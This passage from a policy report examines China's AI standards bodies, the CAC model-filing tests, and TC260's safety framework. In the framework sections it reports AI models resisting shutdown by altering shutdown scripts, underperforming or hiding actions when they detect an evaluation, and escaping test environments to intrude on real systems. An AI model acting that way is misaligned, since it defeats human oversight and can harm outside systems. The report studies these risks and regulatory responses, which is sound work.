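### Do companies shape the standards or learn from them?

Companies might join these committees to bend the rules in their favour, or to find out early what the state will want.

Companies have chances to influence the text of the standards. Ten of the 17 companies that signed a Chinese AI safety pledge in December 2024 had input into the generative AI standard, the China Media Project found. In June 2026 experts from Huawei's device business, iFlytek and Hisense, which all sell AI devices, helped to review standards that grade how intelligent such devices are, according to SESEC's *Summary of China’s SAC/TC28 Standards Week of 2026* (2026). The government left vague what counts towards the AI Plus target for smart terminals, and these grades could help to settle it.

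The rules on AI companions became easier to follow between the draft and the final version. The draft required a person to take over in high-risk situations, such as when a user talks about suicide. The final version calls for "necessary intervention measures" and contacting a guardian or emergency contact. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) notes that the changes generally help industry, but it has no evidence that companies asked for them. The same revision also banned virtual partners for minors, which sellers of companion apps would not have wanted.

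The agent standard is a better test because the objections are on record. Participants in WG9 objected to making it mandatory, but the Standardization Administration approved it as mandatory three months later. Companies may still win concessions on the definition of an agent or on particular requirements, since the drafting is far from finished.

There is also direct evidence that the state uses standards work to instruct companies. Under its founding plan, MIIT's committee is to train companies and guide them to meet its standards in research, production and management. MIIT's 2024 guidelines on AI standards set targets of more than 50 new national and industry standards by 2026 and more than 1,000 companies promoting and applying them, though both targets could be met without making any model safer. SESEC's *SAC/SC42 2nd Standards Week 2025* (2026) describes these guidelines as the main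 guide for SC42's work.

The size of the groups also suggests that they are more useful for learning about upcoming standards than for negotiating them. Siemens can hardly expect to steer Chinese security policy as one of more than 200 organisations in a meeting. SESEC advises European companies to stay engaged so that they can follow developments and manage compliance.

Official bodies also outnumber AI companies in TC260's lists of drafters. Its January 2026 draft guide on the safe use of AI lists 22 organisations. Six are technology companies: ByteDance's Volcano Engine, Kuaishou, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Xiaomi and Ant Group. Two are state-owned banks, and nearly all the others are government centres and state research institutes.

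The evidence suggests that companies learn about the big decisions, such as whether a standard binds and which political content counts as a risk, rather than shape them. Companies probably have more influence over definitions and technical requirements, where their engineers know more than the officials do. Comparing the comment drafts and the companies' submitted comments with the final texts would show how much influence they have.

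Either way, a seat is useful, but four of the six main frontier developers are missing from the published lists. Of the six, only Alibaba is on TC28's roster of 114 people, through its cloud arm, and only Alibaba and ByteDance are among the named drafters of the January guide. DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax are on neither list, though they may well have joined SC42 or WG9, which have hundreds of members between them. Any that have not joined will tend to hear about new requirements later than their larger rivals.

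## What must a model pass before it serves the Chinese public?

Before offering a chatbot to the public in mainland China, a company must file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Officials test the model before release and issue a filing number only once they are satisfied. The tests deal almost entirely with the content a model produces and hardly cover what someone could do with its abilities.

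### Who has to file

The legal basis is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023; English text in AGORA), which the CAC and six other central bodies issued in July 2023 and which took effect that August. The measures cover anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the mainland public, including through an API. Article 9 makes these providers responsible as "producers" of online content, so a company is responsible for its chatbot's output much as a publisher is for an article. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report the matter to the authorities.

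Article 17 requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms. The April 2023 draft would have required an assessment from every provider (Library of Congress, 2023). The final wording is narrower, but officials still apply it to public-facing generative AI in general, and perhaps to some products meant only for businesses, according to Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk based on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024.

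Article 2 exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A bank's internal assistant and a university's experimental model need no filing. The exemption also covers a developer's most capable unreleased model, even if hundreds of the company's engineers and agents use it every day. This is a large gap for frontier risks, because a model can escape control or help an insider with an attack before it is released.

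A separate procedure covers some of this exempt work. In April 2026, MIIT and nine other institutions issued final rules on AI ethics reviews. AI Safety in China reports that universities, research institutes and companies must set up ethics committees to review projects before they start, and that certain high-risk projects also need expert review. The institution's own committee or an outside service centre conducts the review, so the CAC does not test the model.

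### How filing works

There are two procedures with similar names. The older one, algorithm registration, dates from the March 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. Companies could complete it up to ten working days after launch, and lawyers who spoke to Bit Wise described it as largely a formality. When chatbots arrived, the CAC added a much harder procedure for large models without spelling it out in the Interim Measures. One lawyer told Bit Wise that the practice had started first and formal law-making might follow.

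The Guangzhou city government's guide to filing sets out the procedure for large models in six steps.

1. The company notifies the provincial cyberspace office and obtains the filing form.
2. It prepares its documents, following the form and the points that officials will assess.
3. It assesses its own model, writes up the results and sets up test accounts.
4. It submits the documents and accounts to the provincial office.
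5. The provincial office reviews the documents and runs its own safety tests. If the model passes, the office sends the application to the CAC. If not, the company revises its documents or adjusts the model, then resubmits.
6. The CAC reviews the documents again and carries out a technical review. It either issues a filing number or sends the company back to the beginning.

The documents include the security assessment report, the user agreement, the privacy policy, the rules for the people who label training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The company must also supply two types of test account, one with its additional moderation switched on and one without. Officials can therefore check the model's unfiltered answers.

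Specialists have disagreed about whether this amounts to a licence. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who reported lawyers' observations that many firms only had to register their assessments with local offices. It also quotes Matt Sheehan, who wrote that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model. The interviews and the Guangzhou guide both support Sheehan. The licence is unusual, though, because a company can hardly fail permanently, as it adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes for many rounds.

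The CAC publishes only successful filings, so outsiders cannot calculate a pass rate. The Chinese news outlet 36kr estimated in May 2024 that about 45% of the country's 305 models had filed. Bit Wise cautions against treating the rest as failures, because research institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have applied.

Companies that build an app on someone else's filed model register with the local cyberspace office and, according to the Guangzhou guide, do not have to submit a security assessment report. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), published on 20 November, gives the latest official count and tells providers to display the name of the model they use and its filing or registration number.

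| Date | Services filed | Apps registered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 | Digital Policy Alert |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 | MLex |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 | Yicai |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 | Cyberspace Administration of China |

The earlier figures come from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). In the first ten months of 2026 the CAC accepted 497 services, more than the 446 in all of 2025.

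Filing has also become faster, at least in Beijing, which had 216 filed models by February 2026. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) credits the city's one-on-one guidance for applicants. The shorter wait could mean that companies are better prepared or that officials look less closely, and the number of filed models cannot show which.

The range of filed products has widened too. Seven AI services that run on the phone itself completed filing in July and August 2026. Three more followed in September and October, along with one AI companion service. The rules on AI companions took effect on 15 July. They cover services that offer "continuous emotional interaction", and they require parental consent for users under 14 and separate modes for different age groups.

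### The 31 risks

The tests are in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), better known as GB/T 45654-2025, a standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. It replaced TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document numbered TC260-003, and keeps its list of 31 risks in five groups. DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's cloud arm helped draft the 2025 standard, and Zhipu had helped with the 2024 document.

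| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, obscenity, false information | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, disclosure of trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, breaches of privacy | 20 |
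| Unsuitability for sensitive services | 2 | Gross errors or useless answers in medicine or finance | 20 |

The developer writes its own test questions. It needs a bank of at least 2,000, updated at least monthly, covering every type of content and every language the service supports. The minimums in the table add up to 1,130 questions, and the developer can decide how to distribute the other 870. It could include requests for help with a pathogen, under "harm to health" or "terrorism", but it isn't required to.

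Testing starts with the training data. Before collecting from a website or other source, the developer checks a random sample. It must skip the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", meaning that it falls under any of the 29 risks in the first four groups. The developer repeats the check after collection, with the same limit, and then filters all the data. In the assessment that follows, people examine at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be clean. Software checks at least 10% of each type, and at least 98% of those items must be clean.

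### A worked example

Three further tests measure the model's answers. The 2025 text keeps the pass marks from 2024 but moves the two for refusals from the main body to an appendix of reference methods, which gives companies some room to argue for another approach. The 90% mark for acceptable answers is a requirement in the main body. Under the reference method, a model that misses any one of the marks does not comply.

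Suppose a model gives 912 acceptable answers to 1,000 questions, refuses 284 of 300 questions it must refuse, and refuses 18 of 300 it should answer.

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers | 1,000 questions | At least 90% | 91.2% | Pass |
| Refusal of prohibited questions | 300 questions | At least 95% | 94.7% | Fail, one refusal short |
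| Refusal of ordinary questions | 300 questions | At most 5% | 6% | Fail, three refusals too many |

The standard requires the model to score at least 90% in two rounds of the test for acceptable answers, one judged by people and one by software. The example assumes that it scored 912 in each round.

Chance can decide the result with samples this small. A model whose true refusal rate on prohibited questions is exactly 95% would fail about four in ten tests of 300 randomly drawn questions. At 96% it would fail about one in seven, and at 97% about one in fifty. A careful developer would therefore aim well above 95%. But a model tuned to refuse more readily will usually also refuse more harmless questions, and it may refuse no more than 5% of those.

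The bank of questions that a model should answer must cover China's political system, beliefs, image, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as subjects such as geography and health. Because the model must give acceptable answers to many political questions, a developer cannot pass by teaching it to avoid politics altogether.

An application can continue even if the model misses a required mark. TC260-003 allowed a company to report that it only partly met the requirements, if it explained why, and GB/T 45654 does not specify what officials should do when a result falls short. The lawyers' accounts suggest that officials would send the company back to tune the model further.

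### What developers build to pass

Most of the control has to come from training, because the standard makes it difficult to pass by adding a strict filter to an uncontrolled model. The 90% mark applies to the model's output before any other processing, and officials can check this using test accounts without added moderation.

The developer first filters the training data by keyword, by classifier (a smaller model that sorts text into categories) and by hand. It then has people write or label examples of safe answers, and at least one reviewer must approve each example. The developer fine-tunes the model on these examples, runs the test questions, retrains the model where it does badly and tests it again. The standard describes the question bank as a tool for both improving and testing the model, so a model may do well partly because its developer trained it on similar questions.

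Once the service is running, software checks what users type. The keyword list for these checks should have at least 10,000 entries and be updated weekly. It should include at least 200 keywords for each of the eight political and social risks in the first group. A provider must announce that it will suspend users who repeatedly enter prohibited material. TC260-003 set the limit at three times in a row or five times in a day, while the newer standard lets the provider choose the limit.

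Providers must also have enough staff to monitor the service, given its size. Their duties include tracking national policy so that the keyword list can quickly reflect any change. Providers must repeat their safety assessment after an important model update. AI that runs on a phone is harder to monitor, so the standard requires a built-in module that screens output, keeps logs and downloads new keywords whenever the phone is online.

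Some of the requirements are ordinary security engineering. Developers must look for backdoors in their models, audit the software they build on, monitor for malicious inputs and keep the systems used for training separate from those that serve users. The 2025 standard covers backdoors, which TC260-003 did not mention, but it drops the older document's requirement that companies assess the supply chain for their chips and its ban on training with information that China's internet rules block.

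It is unclear how much of this happens as written. In its introduction to the translated standard, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) questions whether China can enforce the stricter measures, given that companies are competing fiercely and releasing new models quickly.

### Political answers, in the app and in the weights

Controls that developers train into the model should remain when someone downloads the weights and runs them elsewhere. The keyword filters and monitoring staff cover only the company's own service.

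The small 2025 test by the China Media Project fits this prediction. Its researchers put their question about Uyghur exchange programmes to DeepSeek's R1-0528 model through OpenRouter, a third-party provider, rather than DeepSeek's app, and still got a stock answer. That answer cannot have come from the app's filters, so it most likely came from training. However, OpenRouter forwards requests to various hosts, which can include a model's own developer, so the test is weaker evidence than running the downloaded weights on a private computer would be.

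The answers also show that counting only phrases such as "I cannot answer" would understate political control. DeepSeek's model and Zhipu's GLM-4.5 avoided the Uyghur question without openly declining it. When the researchers asked GLM-4.5 about Taiwan's democratisation, it replied that there was "no such thing". The standard encourages this behaviour by limiting refusals on subjects such as China's political system and history.

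A better measurement would compare answers to a few hundred questions, asked in Chinese and English, from the company's app, the downloaded weights and the model before safety tuning. It would count refusals, official positions and substantive answers separately. Differences between the app and the weights would show the effect of the filters, and differences between the tuned and untuned models would show the effect of safety tuning. Any bias in the untuned model would come from its training data.

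Filtering the training data could leave such a bias. CSET's translation of a draft companion standard on training data, *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, notes that the draft's idea of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. A user who downloads a model can retrain it to answer more freely, but may find it harder to add facts that were missing from its training data.

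### Labels and enforcement

Providers must also label what their models generate. The Interim Measures required labels on images and video in 2023, by reference to older rules on synthetic media. The mandatory rules in force since September 2025 go further by requiring both labels that people can see or hear and hidden labels in a file's metadata, which platforms can use to identify AI content that users upload.

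Labelling is much easier to police than a refusal rate, because an official can find an unlabelled video without access to the model behind it. Labelling has come up repeatedly in enforcement. In February 2026 the CAC cracked down on false information that people had spread without AI labels, according to that month's AI bulletin from the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the CAC sanctioned the apps Jianying and Jimeng AI over labelling violations. Both belong to ByteDance, so enforcement has reached one of the main developers, though not over its chatbot's behaviour.

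The CAC published another batch of enforcement cases on 15 September. *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* (HexCode, 2026) highlights one on labelling AI content and one on an intermediary service for accessing large models. Such intermediaries are a weak point in the filing system if they give the public access to models that never went through it.

The CAC also ran a national campaign against AI misuse in 2026. In the first phase, it dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed over 6 million items of content, according to Merits & Tree's July bulletin. In September, People's Daily Online's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) gave figures of 5.61 million items, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. That content total is lower than July's, so it presumably covers a later phase. The targets were false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation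 of real people and harm to minors.

The Interim Measures' own penalties are mild. Where no other law applies, officials can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order it to correct the problem. If the company refuses or the case is serious, they can suspend the service, which is still a major threat to a chatbot company. Because they can do this at any time after launch, companies have a reason to keep up their controls once they have their filing number.

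### Does filing build useful skills or use up the safety budget?

Filing could help prepare developers and the state for frontier risks. Developers learn to write test questions, train classifiers, tune refusals and monitor a service. They could use the same methods to filter dangerous biology out of training data or to stop a model from explaining how to write malware. The state has access to models before release and can hold them back, and officials could add questions about pathogens to their tests without a new law. Bit Wise suggests that a licensing system of this kind could become a formidable tool for governing frontier risks.

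The skills transfer only partly. A refusal test measures whether a model answers a question, not whether it has the knowledge, and someone who downloads the weights may be able to train the refusals away. Single questions also reveal little about an agent that can plan, use software and hide its mistakes. The pass marks are far too low for questions about weapons. If a model refused 95% of prohibited requests, and each attempt were independent, a user who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. A regulator can tolerate that risk for an insult or a forbidden slogan, but not for instructions that could help start an epidemic.

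The opposing argument is that content controls take money and people that frontier safety needs. The routine work is heavy. It consists of weekly keyword updates, monthly question updates, human review of every safety example and another assessment after each important model update. A start-up's few safety staff could easily spend all their time on it. Managers may also come to treat a filing number as proof that a model is safe, even though nobody has tested it for the most serious risks.

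Money spent on filing might not otherwise go to frontier safety. If Chinese labs treat safety mostly as compliance, as Graylin says, a lab freed from content controls would probably spend the savings on better models rather than biosecurity tests. Developers do not publish how many people work on each type of safety, so the claim that filing displaces frontier work remains a guess. The claim is most plausible for companies whose researchers already want to do frontier safety work and have to compete for staff.

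The standards show the loss of attention most clearly. TC260-003 told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on the risk that models could help to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. It set no test for any of this, but it brought these risks to the attention of every company that applied. GB/T 45654 omits the passage. The drafters may have thought that it belonged in TC260's governance framework, which does discuss these dangers, or that a national standard should include only what an assessor can check. A company can now read the whole standard and pass every test in it without considering whether its model could help to make a weapon.

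## What does the state ask of developers about catastrophic risks?

TC260's voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework, rather than the filing tests, contains most of what the state asks of developers about weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control. Over the framework's three versions, TC260 has stopped treating loss of control as a distant possibility and now lists cases in which models have reportedly resisted or evaded control. Only one binding standard known to be in preparation relates to these risks, and it covers AI agents.

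### Three versions of the framework

TC260 released the three versions in September 2024, 2025 and 2026, each during China's national cybersecurity week. The first version's introduction, in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), presents the framework as a way to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of proposals China made to other countries in 2023. So the framework has had a foreign audience from the start, and TC260 publishes it in Chinese and English.

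In the 2024 version, TC260 said it could not rule out a future AI that would obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report. In 2025, TC260 added that a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence might come first. It also made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles, which an expert commentary on the CAC's website explained as a guard against threats to human survival.

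Version 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026. TC260 worked on it with the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology centre, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng explains the main change by saying that models have moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks, so their actions online now have effects in the physical world.

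| Version | Loss of control | Other additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2024 | A future AI might seek power and compete with humans for control | Starting point: risks built into AI and risks from its use |
| 2.0, September 2025 | A sudden leap in intelligence might come first; prevention becomes a principle | Risk grading; effects on jobs and ethics; a warning about extremists and weapons |
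| 3.0, September 2026 | Models have reportedly resisted shutdown, hidden their abilities and attacked outside systems | Separate sections on agents, robots and AI's effect on cybersecurity; a risk framework for agents |

### Models that resist shutdown and hide their abilities

TC260 now lists "behaviour that deviates from expectations" among the built-in flaws of AI models, along with hallucination and unreliable safeguards. To finish a task, a model may break rules, bypass protections and take system permissions or outside resources without authorisation. It may also deceive its evaluators, hide what it can do or refuse a user's instructions.

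A box in the text describes three kinds of behaviour, which TC260 attributes to industry reports.

- Some models kept working after a user told them to shut down, for example by changing or disabling the shutdown script.
- Some recognised that they were in an evaluation, then deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done in order to get a better verdict.
- Some broke out of their test environment to raise their scores and intruded into real systems outside it.

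TC260 names no developers. The last item resembles a July 2026 incident, mentioned in The Straits Times, in which escaped OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. A month later, Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, so Chinese officials can't treat this as a problem with American models alone.

The move from a future scenario to reported behaviour gives developers something they can test, since they can't check a current model for a rise to power that might happen in ten years. For example, a developer can give a model a task and access to its own shutdown script, order it to stop halfway through, and count how often it stops.

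The same cases complicate the state's own testing. TC260 concedes that such behaviour challenges the effectiveness of safety evaluations. If a model can tell when it is being evaluated, its answers to a provincial cyberspace office may not show how it will behave with the public.

The new section on cybersecurity covers both deliberate misuse and loss of control. TC260 describes attackers who give orders in plain language and build attack tools that run by themselves, while defences based on fixed rules and known samples stop working. It also describes an agent with a legitimate task that attacks another system without being told to, and warns that in severe cases this could cause sudden, widespread incidents.

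TC260's wording on self-improvement is stronger than some English coverage suggests. According to the Korea Times' summary of an opinion column, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026), the framework warns that AI "may show a self-accelerating trend". In the Chinese preface, TC260 writes that AI has already shown one.

The principle on loss of control calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI always stays under human control. The list closely follows a clause in the 15th Five-Year Plan, but appears in lower-level guidance that engineers might read.

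### Grading an example system

Under the framework's principles, the response to a risk should match the risk's grade. The grade depends on where people use the system, how intelligent it is, and how widely people use it. Appendix 1 covers the grading.

A developer might have an unreleased model that can find and exploit software flaws without help, and 300 of its engineers might use that model to write code.

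| Factor | Assessment of the example |
|---|---|
| Use | Ordinary software work inside one company, though with access to valuable servers |
| Intelligence | Near the top of what exists |
| Scale | Very small |

The model's risk level depends on how an assessor combines the factors. If the highest factor sets the level, the model is high-risk before anyone outside the company has used it. If the assessor averages the factors, its level is somewhere in the middle, possibly below that of a much weaker assistant that millions of hospital patients use.

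For frontier risks, a model's grade should be based on its highest-rated factor. A model that can break into a power company's network is dangerous even if only one person has access to it. Use and scale are better guides to harms that grow with the number of users, such as false medical advice. A developer could also cite limited use and small scale to justify grading its most capable internal model too low.

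### What the framework leaves open

Guidance on catastrophic risk has to specify the level of capability at which a developer must increase protection, when it must stop, who checks its work, and who may see the results.

The principles in TC260's framework include a model's intelligence as a factor in grading, but they don't tie it to a test score or a specific dangerous ability. They also call for people to "actively study" shared rules for responding to catastrophic AI risks. That wording implies that China has no such agreed rules yet, so a developer that wanted a threshold for, say, help with pathogens would have to look elsewhere or set its own.

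The principles call for timely measures against risks to national security or to human survival and development, but they don't specify what the measures are or who decides on them. Because the principles are voluntary, they can't oblige a company to halt training or internal use of a model, and the CAC's filing powers don't cover that either.

Outside checks have more official support. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes a system that combines company self-assessment, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, says that China still needs routine professional testing to detect contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of safety guardrails.

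Both officials work for bodies that helped write the framework, so Wang's account of the gaps deserves weight. None of the three tests on Wang's list would measure whether a model can help make a weapon or escape control, although a test of guardrails would show how easily a user could get such help. The Straits Times also reports that Chinese standards allow developers to commission outside assessments, but China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies.

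The public sees very little of this because developers submit their safety assessments only to officials. A company could test a model for every behaviour listed in TC260's box, find that it shows all of them, and keep the results private without breaking the filing rules.

The framework has separate guidelines for model developers, for those who deploy AI applications, for those who run them and for users. The guidelines for model developers fill only about two pages of the Chinese text. In CNR's summary of the general expectation, companies should build safety into each stage from design to retirement and have procedures to detect, locate and deal with problems. Developers could meet this expectation with very different amounts of work.

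### Agents get specific requirements first

The framework's second appendix, on managing the risks of agents, is nine pages long in Chinese, three times as long as the appendix on grading. TC260 sorts the risks by what an agent does. An agent can misuse its identity or permissions, misunderstand a task while planning, call a tool that an attacker has tampered with, or rely on a corrupted memory.

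Most of these are ways for an outsider to turn an agent against its user. The committee took a similar approach earlier in 2026 in a 90-page report on agents, which identifies 11 threats. AI Safety in China finds that the report deals mainly with near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools. But the report also proposes limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which would help whether an attacker had caused the agent to go wrong or it had done so by itself.

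The CAC and other agencies went further in May 2026 with joint guidelines on agents. According to The Straits Times, developers must get better at discovering, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines name "operational loss of control" as a security risk. This is a much less extreme idea than an AI that competes with humanity for power, since it would include an office assistant that deletes the wrong folder, and it is much easier for a regulator to act on. The Straits Times report mentions no penalties.

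In June, Xinhuanet, the website of the state news agency, and CAICT published a guide that sorts assistant agents into five levels of protection. Xinhuanet (2026) describes level 1 as basic compliance and level 5 as protection in depth against advanced, persistent attackers. Higher levels mean better protection, unlike the grades in TC260's framework, which rise with danger. Assessors would review documents, check settings and try to break in.

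Several of the guide's measures would restrain a misbehaving agent as well as protect it. Under the guide, agents should run in isolation from other systems, have only the permissions they need, and get a person's approval for dangerous operations. Where several agents work together, someone should monitor their behaviour as a group. For government offices, the guide also calls for ideological review of an agent's output, making it another document that covers both political content and control over actions.

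The guide's drafting team recommends building agents on authoritative sources of knowledge, and Xinhuanet promotes its own sources as an example. This commercial interest is a reason to be careful about treating the guide as a neutral measure of safety, though it doesn't make the technical advice wrong.

Only the agent standard, due by the end of 2027, will be mandatory. Until then, developers have a voluntary framework, the May guidelines and a voluntary rating scheme. All three agree on the main precautions, so a company that adopts those precautions now is unlikely to waste its money.

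### What happens in an emergency

On 22 September 2025, a week after version 2.0 of the framework, TC260 issued practice guidelines to help organisations classify, grade and respond to AI security incidents. AI Safety in China notes that the guidelines do not explicitly address frontier risks.

The general procedure would still be useful in a frontier emergency, since a company would still have to identify the problem and decide how serious it is. But the right response can differ. After a data leak, a company fixes the vulnerability and informs the people affected. If an agent has copied itself to servers elsewhere, the company may first have to find every copy, and may need help from the servers' owners or a foreign government.

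China has since agreed to a channel that could help with this. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026) reports that after Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a line of communication with China for incidents involving "super intelligence". For China to use it well, developers would have to tell their own government quickly if a model escaped, even one they had not released. The 2025 guidelines are the obvious place to set out how developers should report this.

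### Officials have begun to speak more strongly

Around the end of 2025, CAICT acknowledged that artificial general intelligence could bring loss-of-control risks but ranked them as a medium-to-low priority for governance because it thought them unlikely in the near term, according to AI Safety in China. It was more concerned about present-day misuse. Its tests of coding models found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

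That ranking is defensible, because an agency with few testers will prevent more harm by working on attacks that criminals can already attempt. CAICT says in the preface to its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) that defences for AI are still at an exploratory stage and that testing is becoming harder. But risk depends on severity as well as likelihood, and work on preventing a rare catastrophe has to start long before it looks likely, especially if the tests do not exist yet.

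Senior officials said much more about loss of control in 2026. In June, Premier Li Qiang warned that humanity could end up "losing control" of AI if governments delayed regulation, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026). In July, Xi told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference that AI should "always remain under human control". Version 3.0 of the framework used almost the same words two months later. Xi also spoke of AI's intrinsic and derivative risks, two of the categories in TC260's classification, so the committee and the leadership seem to be borrowing language from each other.

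On 10 September, Concordia AI reported that the CAC, too, had flagged loss of control and the risks of combining AI with biology. The warning about biology stands out because the CAC's filing tests don't require any questions on it.

Xi repeated the point about human control at the White House on 24 September, as The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports. He was still calling for cooperation on AI safety in November, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

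None of this means that the state supports slowing down. When Dario Amodei, head of the American developer Anthropic, proposed a coordinated slowdown in September, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering", SCSP reports. The position is consistent if officials believe that China can keep AI under control at the current pace of development. They have not explained how it would do so, and TC260's own preface raises doubts about whether it can.

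Some of the strong language is also about other countries' AI. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote on 13 September that advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure. This warning is an argument for better Chinese defences, and perhaps for stronger Chinese models, but it contains no request that DeepSeek or Alibaba address the dangers of their own systems.

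It is hard to tell how much official opinion has changed since CAICT's ranking. CAICT and TC260 answer to different agencies, so they may simply disagree. A new CAICT ranking that placed loss of control higher would be better evidence of a shift than another speech.

### An early draft of binding rules, or a signal with little force?

The framework can be read as a preview of what the law will require of developers in a few years, as Sheehan and Singer expected when they wrote about version 2.0. Chinese regulators often work this way, adding narrow rules for one technology after another, which The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* calls "small-incision" legislation. In CNR's report, Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance describes a similar path, in which users and security companies pool their experience in a group standard that may then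 become an industry or national standard.

The development of policy on AI agents supports this reading. Within 2026, it moved from a research report to joint guidelines and an approved project for a mandatory standard. This was fast for any regulator, and came despite the objections in TC260's working group.

The history of the other frontier risks suggests the opposite. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that they appeared in plans for technical standards in early 2025. But China's first national standards on AI security, finalized that year, covered only current harms, according to *AI Safety in China*. Drafting had begun before the framework existed, which may explain the lack of new tests, but not why GB/T 45654 dropped its predecessor's warning about these risks.

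A sceptic can also point to the framework's diplomatic uses. TC260 wrote the first version to implement a foreign policy initiative and released the third version ten days before Xi met Trump. A bilingual document about human control supports China's claim to be a responsible power, whether or not any Chinese developer changes its tests.

The planned standards for an AI system's whole life cycle could settle what the state asks of developers about catastrophic risks. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a digest of press reports, relays a description of the plan as among the most comprehensive efforts against AI escaping human control. That description is premature, because until TC260 or another committee publishes a draft, nobody can tell whether the standards will include any test for loss of control.

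For now, the framework looks like an early draft of requirements for agents and a sign of official concern about most other catastrophic risks. Customers are less likely to see biological misuse or models deceiving their evaluators than an agent's mistakes, so the state will probably ask developers to do more about those two risks only after pressure from senior leaders or a serious incident.

Even for agents, much depends on details the drafters have yet to settle. The mandatory standard is due to cover emergency shutdown, but almost every product will pass if the test is only whether an off switch works on a cooperative agent. Covering the cases in TC260's framework would require a harder test, in which the agent has an unfinished task and can change its own shutdown script.

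## Does state money come with safety conditions?

An investor can demand safety tests as a condition of investing, even if no law or standard requires them. The Chinese state has had the chance to do this because state-backed investors hold stakes in at least four of the six main developers. Its best-documented investment is in DeepSeek, where the reported terms cover voting, lock-up periods and who may invest, but not safety. The contracts are private, so they could contain an unreported safety clause, but DeepSeek gave its investors very little say over anything.

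### How a guidance fund works

A guidance fund starts with public money from a ministry, a city or a state-owned company. Most are limited partnerships, in which investors, called limited partners, supply the money and a general partner manages it and chooses which companies to fund. Many guidance funds invest through smaller funds instead of buying shares in companies directly. The managers of these smaller funds must raise the rest of the money from banks, companies and private investors.

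Suppose a city supplies 200 million yuan of a 1 billion yuan fund, and the fund buys 5% of a model developer. The city then indirectly owns 1% of the developer. If the city wanted the developer to test its models for biological risks, it would have to persuade the fund's manager, who would have to persuade the developer. The manager's rights depend on the investment agreement, and could include a board seat, regular information or a veto over major decisions such as a sale.

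The fund's manager usually earns an annual fee and a share of the profits. Governments also judge whether the money served their policies, which for years often meant bringing companies to the city. In January 2025 the State Council told governments to stop setting up funds for that purpose. It also told them not to judge a fund by the losses of a single project or year, so that managers would take more risks on young companies. The dangers those rules address are financial, such as hidden local government debt.

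In draft scoring rules from July 2025, the NDRC gave the most weight to how well a fund's investments fit national policy. The 15th Five-Year Plan's safety clauses are part of national policy, so an evaluator could in principle give a fund credit for investments that support them. But a fund manager would find it much easier to show investments in chips and robots than in safety.

### The main funds

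| Fund | Started | Size | Main source of money | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
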